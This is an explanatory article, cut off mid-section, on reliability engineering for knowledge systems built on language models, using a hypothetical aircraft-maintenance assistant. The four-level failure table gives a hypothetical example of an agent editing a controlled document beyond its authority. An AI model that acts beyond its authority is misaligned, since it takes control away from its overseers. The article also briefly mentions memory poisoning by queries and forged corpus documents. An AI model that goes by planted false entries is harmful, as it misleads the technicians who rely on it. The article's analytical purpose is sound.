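# Reliability engineering for knowledge systems built on large language models: error modes, confidence and assurance

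## What an LLM knowledge system is, and what engineers mean by reliability

A knowledge system answers questions from a body of documents or records, or writes and maintains that body. Newer ones rely on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, which also lets it write answers to questions. Reliability engineering is a much older discipline, developed for machines, and later software, whose failures could kill people or lose a great deal of money. It studies how likely a system is to keep doing what its users need for a stated amount of use.

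A hypothetical assistant for maintenance technicians answers 1,000 questions a day from 20,000 controlled documents, which an organisation issues and revises under formal approval so that only one revision is in force at a time. Half the questions are about a value, such as a torque or a pressure limit. Another 30% are about a procedure, and 15% require comparing documents, for instance to find out whether a service bulletin changes a step in the manual. The last 5% have no answer in the corpus (the whole body of documents).

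*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind, built for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The paper cites estimates that aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information. It also cites one job on an Airbus A320 connector that required 62 manual sections and 11 further documents. Some technicians respond by starting work without reading the manual in full, so the alternative to an imperfect assistant is often a manual that has not been fully read.

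### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a technician asks what torque the mounting bolts of the P-40 pump take. Most knowledge systems handle such a question with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates the offline pipeline, which prepares the documents before anyone asks a question, from the online pipeline, which handles each question.

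Offline, the software converts PDFs and scans into text and keeps each piece's page number, section title and date so that later steps can filter by and cite them. If the conversion scrambles a torque table, every later step works from the scrambled version. The software then cuts the text into passages, or chunks. A cut in the wrong place can separate a torque value from the name of the pump it belongs to. In *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026) report that engineers at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, chose chunks of 500 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for a system that searches regulatory filings.

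The index comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends building two. A keyword index finds exact strings such as part numbers, and a second index stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. Maintenance work needs both. Ha and colleagues point out that manufacturers may use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer". A keyword search for one word misses the other, but a string such as "P-40" has to be matched exactly.

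When the question arrives, the system scores the passages against it. At Ontario Power Generation the score of a passage *d* for a question *q* is a weighted sum:

S(d | q) = α · S_semantic(d, q) + (1 − α) · S_keyword(d, q)

A filter admits only passages from the right filing and year or, in the pump example, from the revision in force. A second model, the re-ranker, then reads the question alongside each candidate passage and reorders the candidates by relevance. The company's first system gave the LLM the top 15,000 to 25,000 tokens. Sending far more did not reliably help, because relevant facts get lost in long, noisy inputs, as de Costa and colleagues found.

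Finally, the model writes its answer, say 45 newton metres, with a citation for each claim. The answer is *grounded* if the cited sources support its claims. A grounded answer can still be wrong, because a source can be out of date.

Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call retrieval the primary decision-making component of these systems, and the Cessna system shows why. Its retriever put the right page among the top five for 93.37% of 400 test questions, so for about one question in fifteen the model had to answer without the page it needed.

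### Agents that search, and models that write the store

The pipeline above retrieves only once, so the model cannot go back for a passage that the re-ranker missed. Because of this limit, Ontario Power Generation moved towards an agent, which is a model that calls the search tool itself, reads about five passages, rewords the query and searches again. It opens a whole document only when the expected gain in evidence outweighs the extra time and cost. Complex research tasks typically run for 10 to 20 minutes. An agent can recover from a bad first search, but it may take a different path on each attempt, so its failures can be harder to reproduce and diagnose than those of the fixed pipeline, which retrieves the same passages every time it gets the same question.

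In the other main variant, the model also writes entries into the store. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, built such a system at Tencent and credited the general pattern to Andrej Karpathy. Their model compiles source documents into linked wiki pages, and an agent answers questions by searching the pages and following the links. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several connected facts, the system's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) was 0.739, against 0.611 for ordinary embedding retrieval. The wiki also introduced errors that a plain index cannot have. Links to nonexistent pages made up 29% to 64% of the detected errors, depending on the corpus. Checks also found facts that no source supported and pages that contradicted each other.

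A false entry in such a store can outlive the answer that produced it, because the model may retrieve it later and copy it into new entries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that falsehoods would capture the store in fewer than half of their runs with frontier models. Falsehoods captured it in 85% of those runs, and in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model. They treat their synthetic test world as a bound on the risk rather than a picture of ordinary use. Models copied falsehoods less often where they had stronger prior knowledge, but this is of limited help to a maintenance organisation, because a model is unlikely to have strong prior knowledge of the torque for one particular pump. As a sensible precaution, the wiki-writing agent in *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) may read the source layer but never edit it, and everything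 the model writes goes into a separate layer.

### Fault, error and failure

In all of these designs the LLM is one component among several, and the system can be better or worse than the model inside it. Brooker, in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, gives an example of a system doing better, in which a model that miscounts the letters in a word can still write a line of code that counts them correctly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a system doing worse. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

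To describe such a case, engineers need separate terms for the defect, its effect inside the system, and its effect on the user. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines these terms. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

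In the pump example, suppose someone uploads revision D of the manual and forgets to withdraw revision C. The leftover document is a fault, which lies dormant until a technician asks about the pump. If the retriever then puts the old torque into the model's input, the system contains an error. The system fails if the technician receives the old value as the answer. If the retriever also finds revision D and the model uses that instead, the error disappears without causing a failure. Many errors end this way, which is why checks between components are worth having. The chain also runs from one component to the next. When the retriever fails to deliver the right passage, that failure is an external fault for the model.

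The word "adjudged" matters more with LLMs than with ordinary programs. When a model misreads a correct passage, nobody can point to the defective line of code. An engineer might blame the model's training, the prompt, the length of the input or the decision to use that model. Engineers often settle on the cause that someone can fix.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures. If the assistant replies that it cannot find the torque, although the manual contains it, the service has failed but the technician knows to look elsewhere. If it gives the wrong torque with a citation, the technician has no warning that the service has failed. In the running example, a *serious failure* is an answer presented as correct that would lead a technician to do the wrong thing.

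### Reliability, capability, safety and security

Reliability is the probability that a system provides the required service without failure, for stated users, conditions and amount of use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, contrasts this with a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks. Such a score measures capability, and can inform a claim about reliability only with an argument that links the selected tasks to the ones users will bring.

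Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate ones. A system can easily be reliable, safe or secure without being all three. An assistant that gets the paint code wrong one time in ten is unreliable but hardly dangerous. One that fails once in 10,000 questions may still be unsafe if that question concerns a flight-control lock. Someone who inserts a forged bulletin into the corpus has breached security, and the breach may cause both failures and harm.

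The gap between capability and reliability depends partly on how reliability is defined. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of releases had brought only small gains in reliability, well behind the gains in accuracy. But they measured reliability independently of accuracy, through consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail. This is useful for diagnosis, because consistent failures are easier to find and guard against. But an assistant that always gives a technician the wrong torque value is not reliable, and the definition based on required service reflects this by including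 correctness.

### How often the system fails

No one can test every question. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, made the same point about conventional programs, whose possible inputs outnumber any feasible set of tests by many orders of magnitude. They proposed a statistical approach, in which an engineer describes the inputs a program will receive and how often each occurs, then selects tests in proportion to those frequencies. This description is called the *operational profile*, and for the maintenance assistant it begins with the split of 50, 30, 15 and 5%.

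The profile matters because the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a thousand obsolete documents that nobody asks about do less damage than one wrong row in a table that technicians use every morning.

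The engineer also needs an *oracle*, a method for judging whether an answer is a failure. This can mean comparing a torque value with the manual, or having an experienced technician check a procedure against a checklist. The oracle's verdict can be wrong, since it may miss a wrong answer or reject a good one.

For a conventional program in a fixed state, each input *x* either fails or does not. With the oracle's verdict written as 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the probability of failure on the next input is the sum of the frequencies of the failing inputs. In a knowledge system it is more practical to group questions into kinds. If *wᵢ* is the frequency of kind *i*, and *pᵢ* the probability that a question of that kind gets a failing answer, then the failure probability per question is

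p = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ

where the frequencies add up to 1. The failure rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Kind of question | Frequency *wᵢ* | Failure probability *pᵢ* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Ask for a procedure | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Compare documents | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| No answer in the corpus | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| All questions | 1.00 | | 0.030 |

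At 1,000 questions a day, this means 30 failing answers. A third of them are responses to unanswerable questions, the rarest kind, which the assistant should have declined. If the same assistant is used in a workshop where 30% of questions are look-ups, 20% procedures, 40% comparisons and 10% unanswerable, the failure probability rises to 5.1% with no change to the software. Real scores also depend on the mix of questions. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Weighting these scores gives about 87% for a user whose questions resemble the easier test nine times in ten, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

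The sum counts all failures equally, so an engineer who cares about serious failures has to recalculate it using only those. It also covers only one question. If failures are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.03, a technician who asks 20 questions has a 54% chance of getting no failures.

The Cessna study shows how much work it takes to get from published scores to this formula. Its 400 questions, which a model wrote and specialists reviewed, are split equally among procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications, but nobody has shown that technicians ask in those proportions. The answers reached 87.20% semantic similarity to the reference answers. Similarity is a weak oracle for this work because "54 newton metres" is very similar to "45 newton metres". Both choices are acceptable in a feasibility study, but because of them, 87.20% can't be read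 as the chance of a correct answer.

### What carries over from safety-critical software

Zhao argues that the concepts of software reliability still apply to LLMs, but that the modelling becomes much harder. Pan and colleagues agree that the established methods still apply, with some terms reinterpreted. A "repair", for example, may now mean retraining a model or tightening a permission. This seems right, and the formula above is some evidence for it, since it doesn't depend on how the software works, although finding numbers to put into it is difficult.

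One reason is that an LLM usually picks its words partly at random, whereas flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes a test with 30 flawed engineering problems, which a model ought to reject. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of them in one run, 26 in another and 29 in a third. Repeated runs also showed a difference between two OpenAI models whose first scores were statistically hard to tell apart. On a set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. Intermittent failures are not new, as Avižienis and colleagues had already described "elusive" faults that engineers struggle to reproduce. But with an LLM, even a single fixed question can have a failure probability between 0 and 1, so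 one good answer does not show that the model will answer that question correctly every time.

An engineer can specify when a relief valve must open, but nobody can write down the correct answer to every question a technician might ask. An organisation can instead set rules for each kind of question, such as requiring that values come from the revision in force and that procedures include every warning. It also needs a rule for declining to answer. Pan and colleagues count declining as reliable behaviour when the evidence is incomplete, whereas for Zhao it depends on the service the users require. In the running example, declining is the only correct response to the 5% of questions without an answer. When the value is in the manual, declining is a failure, though not a serious one.

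An LLM's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. Musa and Ackerman warned that even in ordinary software, a single bit of input could separate success from failure. Programmers can make a calculator ignore extra spaces, but no one can guarantee that an LLM will give the same answer to "P-40 bolt torque?" and "how tight do the pump bolts go?" Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. Current models may vary far less, but tests still have to include the phrasings technicians actually use, in roughly the proportions they use them.

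Unlike certified software, a knowledge system rarely stays unchanged between releases, because organisations keep revising their controlled documents and a supplier may replace the model or change how it runs. Each change can invalidate part of the earlier evidence, so a measured failure probability applies only to the configuration and period of use in which it was measured.

The last difficulty is judging whether an answer is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues accepted in 2004 that failures can be "subjective and disputable", but with knowledge systems this is an everyday problem. Human raters disagree, and models that act as judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own. Zhao also cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Half of the maintenance assistant's questions have a value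 as their answer, which a reviewer can check against a page. Comparisons are harder to judge because two competent engineers may disagree about whether an omitted difference between documents was important. If they do, the 6% in the table depends on which of them did the marking.

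## The kinds of error and where they arise

To fix a wrong answer, an engineer has to work out where the error began, because each cause needs a different repair. If the assistant gives 54 newton metres for the P-40 pump and the manual gives 45, the software may have scrambled the torque table, the retriever may have missed it, or the model may have misread it.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe sixteen types of error and group them by the pipeline stage that caused them. They built a pipeline much like the one described above, with stages for chunking, retrieval, re-ranking and generation, and ran it on two public sets of questions. DragonBall covers documents from finance, law and medicine, and its English part has 3,108 questions. CLAPnq has 4,946 questions about Wikipedia articles.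 The system got about a quarter of the answers wrong on each set.

### How an early error becomes a wrong answer

Chunks can be too small, too large, or cut in the wrong place. In one test, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and the expected answer was that it faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The chunk with this fact referred only to "the country", because the name was in another chunk, so the retriever gave it a low score. The model instead received a general passage about natural disasters, and answered that the causes were location, climate and topography.

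Retrieval can also fail when the chunks are sound. When asked about the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group and Energex, one system retrieved passages about only Vanguard, and its answer left out Energex. Questions that compare documents are especially prone to this error, because passages from one document can crowd out those from the other.

In the re-ranking example, the question was which of two defendants, Price or Torres, had received the longer prison sentence. The retriever found both defendants' sentences, but the re-ranker put Price's eight years below the cut-off, so only Torres's four years reached the model. The model noted that its sources did not mention Price's sentence, but named Torres anyway. This was a second error, because the model could have declined to answer. Leung and colleagues assign such cases to the earliest stage that went wrong.

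The generation stage has more types of error than any other. In one case, the model was asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The passages it was given did not mention fundraising, and it answered that the company had raised nothing. In another case, it had the right figures for a company's liabilities but added two of them together, so it reported a reduction of $50 million instead of $30 million.

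The table below gives all sixteen types, with the number of wrong answers that an automatic classifier assigned to each.

| Stage | Type of error | What happens | DragonBall | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to make sense alone | 0 | 0 |
| | Underchunking | Chunks mix several topics | 32 | 0 |
| | Context mismatch | A cut separates a fact from what it refers to | 207 | 0 |
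| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search misses a needed chunk | 229 | 180 |
| | Low relevance | The chunks found are only loosely related | 33 | 84 |
| | Semantic drift | The chunks match the words but not the intent | 0 | 1 |
| Re-ranking | Low recall | The re-ranker drops a needed chunk | 53 | 23 |
| | Low precision | The re-ranker promotes irrelevant chunks | 6 | 1 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers when it should decline | 6 | 9 |
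| | Fabricated content | The model adds facts that no source supports | 34 | 87 |
| | Parametric overreliance | The model uses its training instead of the sources | 4 | 46 |
| | Incomplete answer | The model leaves out important details | 17 | 51 |
| | Misinterpretation | The model misreads or misuses the chunks | 178 | 607 |
| | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but beside the question | 14 | 112 |
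| | Chronological inconsistency | The model confuses dates or their order | 3 | 4 |
| | Numerical error | The model miscalculates or misstates a number | 16 | 17 |
| All | | | 832 | 1,222 |

Chunking, retrieval and generation each account for roughly a third of the DragonBall errors, while generation accounts for 76% of those on CLAPnq. CLAPnq has no chunking errors because its articles come already divided into self-contained passages. An organisation with 20,000 scanned manuals would have to divide them itself, and could introduce errors in doing so. The shares also depend on the model. Leung and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably misread fewer passages, which would leave the earlier stages with a larger share of the remaining errors.

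### Finding the stage that failed

The classifier works backwards from the wrong answer. It first identifies the chunks that contain the correct answer. If more than half of them reached the model, it attributes the error to generation. If not, it checks whether the retriever found a needed chunk that the re-ranker then dropped, which would make it a re-ranking error. Otherwise, if fewer than 80% of the question's key concepts appear in the chunks that hold the answer, it attributes the error to chunking, since the search had too little to match. If 80% or more appear, it attributes the error to retrieval. A language model then picks the type of error within that stage ten times, and the classifier uses the most frequent choice.

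To test the classifier, the researchers labelled 406 answers that an LLM judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed 377 as errors and assigned 161 to retrieval, 93 to generation, 77 to chunking and 46 to re-ranking. The classifier chose the same stage in 57.8% of cases and the same type in 40.3%, so the counts in the table are rough. It also assigned too many errors to generation. Of the 122 it placed there, the researchers agreed with only 62. The other 60 began at earlier stages, so replacing the model would not address their cause.

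The "more than half" rule may be part of the reason. Suppose a procedure is spread over three chunks, and the third, which contains a warning, never reaches the model. Because the model received more than half of the chunks, the classifier would attribute the missing warning to the model. Still, the other methods did worse. A language model that was given all the information at once and asked to choose among the sixteen types agreed with the researchers on the type only 31.1% of the time.

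Rough counts can be good enough for deciding where to start. Guided by such counts, Leung and colleagues changed the chunking to split text between sentences and passed more chunks to the model. Errors on DragonBall fell from 832 to 534 with the same model. By the classifier's count, context mismatches fell from 207 to 78 and missed retrievals from 229 to 122. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, presumably because the model now received the right evidence for some questions but still answered them wrongly. The experiment had no comparison with an engineer who simply tried the usual improvements, so it is better evidence that the repairs worked than that sorting the errors first helped.

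### Faults in the documents

Leung and colleagues leave out faults in the corpus and deliberate attacks. This is a large omission for a maintenance organisation because it excludes cases like the leftover revision C.

Outdated information is also a common problem in public chatbots. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also took a rule that applied in one of the UK's four nations and presented it as if it applied everywhere. A similar error can occur with maintenance manuals. A torque value may apply only to pumps above a certain serial number, so an assistant can draw on a correct, current manual and still give the wrong answer for the pump being repaired. The index has to record which units each passage covers, and the assistant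 may have to ask the technician for the serial number, because better retrieval alone will not fix this.

Documents that are all in force can also contradict each other. If a service bulletin gives one torque and the manual another, the organisation needs a rule about which takes precedence, and the assistant must be able to apply it. Without such a rule, the model may pick one value and not mention the conflict to the technician.

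A false document is harder to deal with, because its date and scope may look right. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public radio network NPR, describes a test with 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. NPR wrote the questions with researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The result is less encouraging for a maintenance corpus than for the open web, where fact-checks and rival accounts usually contradict a false story. Often only one maintenance document gives the torque for a pump, and if that document is forged, the system has nothing to compare it with.

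### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sort the claims in an answer by how they relate to the cited pages. The pages may support a claim clearly, support it only in vaguer terms, disagree with each other about it, contradict it, or not mention it.

Their examples come from AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available from a company called AXS. This may well be true, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. Another stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. In a third, two cited sources gave different years for the same film, and the overview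 repeated only one.

A technician can check the answer most quickly by looking up its citation. If the cited page does not mention the torque, a careful technician loses time, and one in a hurry may take the citation as proof without looking it up. A wrong citation also needs a different fix from a wrong answer. If the model reads a passage correctly but attaches the wrong reference to it, improving the retriever does not help, but checking each claim against its cited page could catch the mistake.

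### Errors of agents and of stores that models write

An agent decides what to search for, so it can make a kind of error that a fixed pipeline cannot. Suppose a technician asks whether any bulletin changes the procedure for the P-40 pump. The agent wrongly assumes that the pump belongs to the hydraulic system and searches only the hydraulic bulletins. The search engine returns what was requested. The agent reads the results correctly and reports that no bulletin applies.

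*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a search error and proposes a way to distinguish it from other errors. A trained model reads the whole record of a failed attempt. If the answer is right but in the wrong form, the model reports a format error. If the agent had found enough evidence and still got the answer wrong, it reports a reasoning error. If evidence was missing, it reports a retriever error when a sensible query brought back the wrong documents, and a search error when the query rested on a false assumption. The model also marks the earliest step that went wrong, so that the system can keep everything before it.

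Each diagnosis leads to a different repair. After a retriever error, the system rewords the query and fetches more documents. After a search error, it makes a new plan from the point where the agent went wrong. With the small model Qwen3-8B and ReAct, a common agent design, this method repaired 21.8% of failed attempts across three benchmarks, compared with 12.2% for starting over. However, the method begins with answers that the benchmark has already marked as wrong, and a technician's question does not come with a reference answer.

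Whether an answer counts as a format error depends heavily on the oracle. The benchmarks require an exact match with the reference answer, so "45 N·m" would fail if the reference were "45 newton metres". This is a real failure if another program reads the answer and needs a particular form, but a fault in the marking if a person reads it.

Agents can also carry an error from one round of searching to the next. Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, point out that some systems use their whole draft answer as the next query, so any mistake in the draft steers the search. Their system turns the question into a checklist of facts it needs and searches for those it has not found. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, its F1 score rose from 0.398 with one round of searching to 0.447 with three. For the bulletin question, the checklist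 might include which system the pump belongs to, which would at least give the agent a reason to look it up.

When the model writes the store's entries, false ones can come to dominate it, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Pan and colleagues use the term "zombie memory" for stale entries that the system keeps reusing, typically because the store cannot expire entries or resolve conflicts between them. Suppose the assistant has written "P-40 mounting bolts: 54 newton metres" on a wiki page and copied the figure to three other pages. Correcting the manual does not change any of these pages. The organisation needs a record of which entries came from which, so that it can delete the copies along with the original. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Pan and colleagues cite work in which attackers planted false memories just by asking the system questions.

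### Four levels of diagnosis

Pan and colleagues propose a wider scheme with four levels at which an AI system can fail. The examples in the table apply it to the maintenance assistant.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | A model, retriever, data pipeline or tool gives a bad result | The retriever misses the torque table |
| Operational loop | The agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check, trusts a stale memory or does not stop | The agent answers from an old wiki page without checking the revision |
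| Agentic conduct | The agent does something it has no authority to do, or violates honesty, privacy or safety | The agent edits a controlled document |
| Network and governance | Several agents lose or amplify errors between them, or the organisation's oversight is weak | One agent's summary drops a warning, and the next agent never sees the source |

All sixteen types in Leung and colleagues' scheme fit into the first level, as do unsupported citations. An agent's misdirected searches and the false entries in its store fit mainly into the second. The second level concerns whether the agent ran the checks it was supposed to run. The third concerns whether it acted within its authority, which it can exceed even after running every check.

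A single failure may have causes at several levels. In the revision C case, the retriever returned an obsolete passage, and no later step compared its revision with the one in force. The organisation's procedure had also let someone upload revision D without withdrawing revision C. Filtering out the old passage would prevent only this failure, whereas changing the upload procedure would prevent the same failure for the other 20,000 documents, so it is worth continuing the diagnosis after finding the first faulty component.

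Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, which is open to dispute. In the example with the $50 million, the model correctly named which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more, despite its bad arithmetic. Under the definitions from Avižienis and colleagues, the wrong sum was an error, but the service failed only if the user needed the figure. Such cases are worth recording because the same mistake will produce a wrong answer when the two companies' reductions are closer in size. But counting them as failures would raise the failure rate without any change in what users received, so an engineer should count them separately.

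### Why "hallucination" is too coarse a diagnosis

People often call any confident wrong answer from a language model a hallucination. The word describes how the answer looks to the user, and the user in the pump example would see "54 newton metres" whichever of these errors had occurred. If the model had invented the number, a stricter instruction or a different model might help. Neither would help if the number came from revision C, because a better model would copy the same number. If a badly placed chunk boundary had kept the retriever from finding the right row, the engineer would have to change the chunking and rebuild the index.

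The DragonBall results give some support to this. The classifier labelled only 34 of the 832 errors (about 4%) as fabricated content, and Leung and colleagues suggest that retrieval and chunking deserve more of the attention that hallucination now gets. But the 4% figure depends on a narrow definition of hallucination. The share would be much larger if it included misread passages and answers that should have been refusals. On CLAPnq, fabrication and overreliance on training together made up 11% of errors. The drop from 832 errors to 534 is stronger evidence, because it came entirely from changes outside the model.

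The word is still useful where the cause does not matter. A check that blocks any claim that the sources do not support can stop both an invented torque and a misread one. However, it would let the torque from revision C through, because a source supports it.

### Audits of public systems

The studies so far used research systems on benchmark questions. Xu and colleagues provide the largest audit of citations in systems in public use. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they sent 55,393 trending queries to Google, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Two people rechecked a sample of 100 verdicts and settled their disagreements,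 after which the model's verdict matched theirs in 98 cases.

The true rate is probably lower. The researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which the overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. None of these figures measures how many claims are false, since a claim can be true even if no cited page mentions it, and a cited page can itself be wrong.

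Google has stated that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the system draws on retrieved pages. In the audit, the cited sites were more credible on average than the other first-page results, but their credibility had almost no correlation with whether they supported the claims. This suggests that choosing better sources and representing them faithfully are separate problems, at least in this system.

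In the same data, only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each. If every overview had exactly 13, and each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only 22% of overviews would have support for every claim. The actual share is nearly twice that, which suggests that unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews. Clustering would help engineers, because a bad group of answers is easier to find and repair than errors that could be anywhere.

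Journalists have judged whole answers instead. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The study, which the European Broadcasting Union coordinated and which built on earlier work by the BBC, concluded that the assistants routinely misrepresent news content, whatever the language, country or platform. Broadcasters have an interest in this result because the assistants compete with them for an audience. But they also know their own reporting, so they are well placed to notice when an assistant distorts it.

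Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, however, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Daily testing is good at exposing such changes, which a single round would miss. But repeating a question doesn't widen the range of questions tested, so the audit gives little idea of how often the public gets a bad answer. In a test on UK public services, the Open Data Institute (ODI) also found very high variance and a "long tail" of bad answers, which an average score would hide.

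Full Fact also collects reports of individual mistakes, including one in which the chatbot Grok identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Pan and colleagues recommend using such reports only to learn about causes, since nobody knows how many correct answers there were for each mistake.

### Rates that do not compare

Several other audits from 2026 give error rates for current chatbots. In February, Stanford researchers gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about the day's news (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026; Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports the accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on news topics. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested how often 11 chatbots repeated false claims that were spreading online. Randall's *AI chatbots give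 wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports on a test with financial questions.

| Audit | What counts against the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Not choosing the right option | 4.4%, 5.0% and 6.3% of questions for the best three chatbots |
| Xu and colleagues | A claim that the cited pages do not support | 11.0% of claims |
| NewsGuard | Repeating a false claim | More than 28% |
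| Forum AI | At least one factual error in the response | About 30% of responses, from 9% (ChatGPT) to 43% (Grok) |
| Randall | Not answering correctly | 57% of cases |

These results don't show that chatbots are ten times worse at finance than at news, because a multiple-choice question supplies the right answer among the options. Even the Stanford audit found weaker results when the question rested on a mistaken premise, as when a technician asks how a bulletin changed the pump's torque and the bulletin made no such change. The 57% may also include questions that the chatbot declined to answer, so it need not mean that 57% of the answers were wrong, although the headline suggests that.

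The same set of answers can have different failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which researchers asked more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

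The audits also cannot show a trend when their questions differ. NewsGuard's January test used ten false claims then circulating, and included ChatGPT-5.2, now an older version. The chatbots did much better in August on 30 questions that NewsGuard's researchers had prepared with NPR. They may have improved in between, but the state propaganda tested in August may also have been easier to recognise than the claims used in January.

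Comparisons within one audit are safer because every chatbot faces the same test, but differences in answer length can still distort them. In Forum AI's study, 9% of ChatGPT's responses contained an error and 41% of Claude's did, although Claude had the best average score for source quality. Suppose two chatbots each get 2% of their claims wrong and the errors are independent. About 10% of answers will contain an error for a chatbot that makes five claims per answer, and about 40% for one that makes 25. An assessor would have to count the claims in each answer to find out whether a gap like the one between ChatGPT and Claude reflects accuracy or length.

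## Tracing errors to harm and setting a target

An engineer who knows where an error began can repair it, but still has to decide which errors to repair first and how rare the remaining ones must be. Both decisions depend on the harm a wrong answer can do. Safety engineers trace that harm either by following an error forward to its consequences or by working back from the harm to its causes. Four of their methods suit the maintenance assistant. These methods reveal different hazards, and some take far more work than others.

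### How severity depends on reliance

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the reader does with it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused it.

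The chatbot's answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to the page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on its website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument because it saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not have flown at short notice if the full fare had been the only option. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

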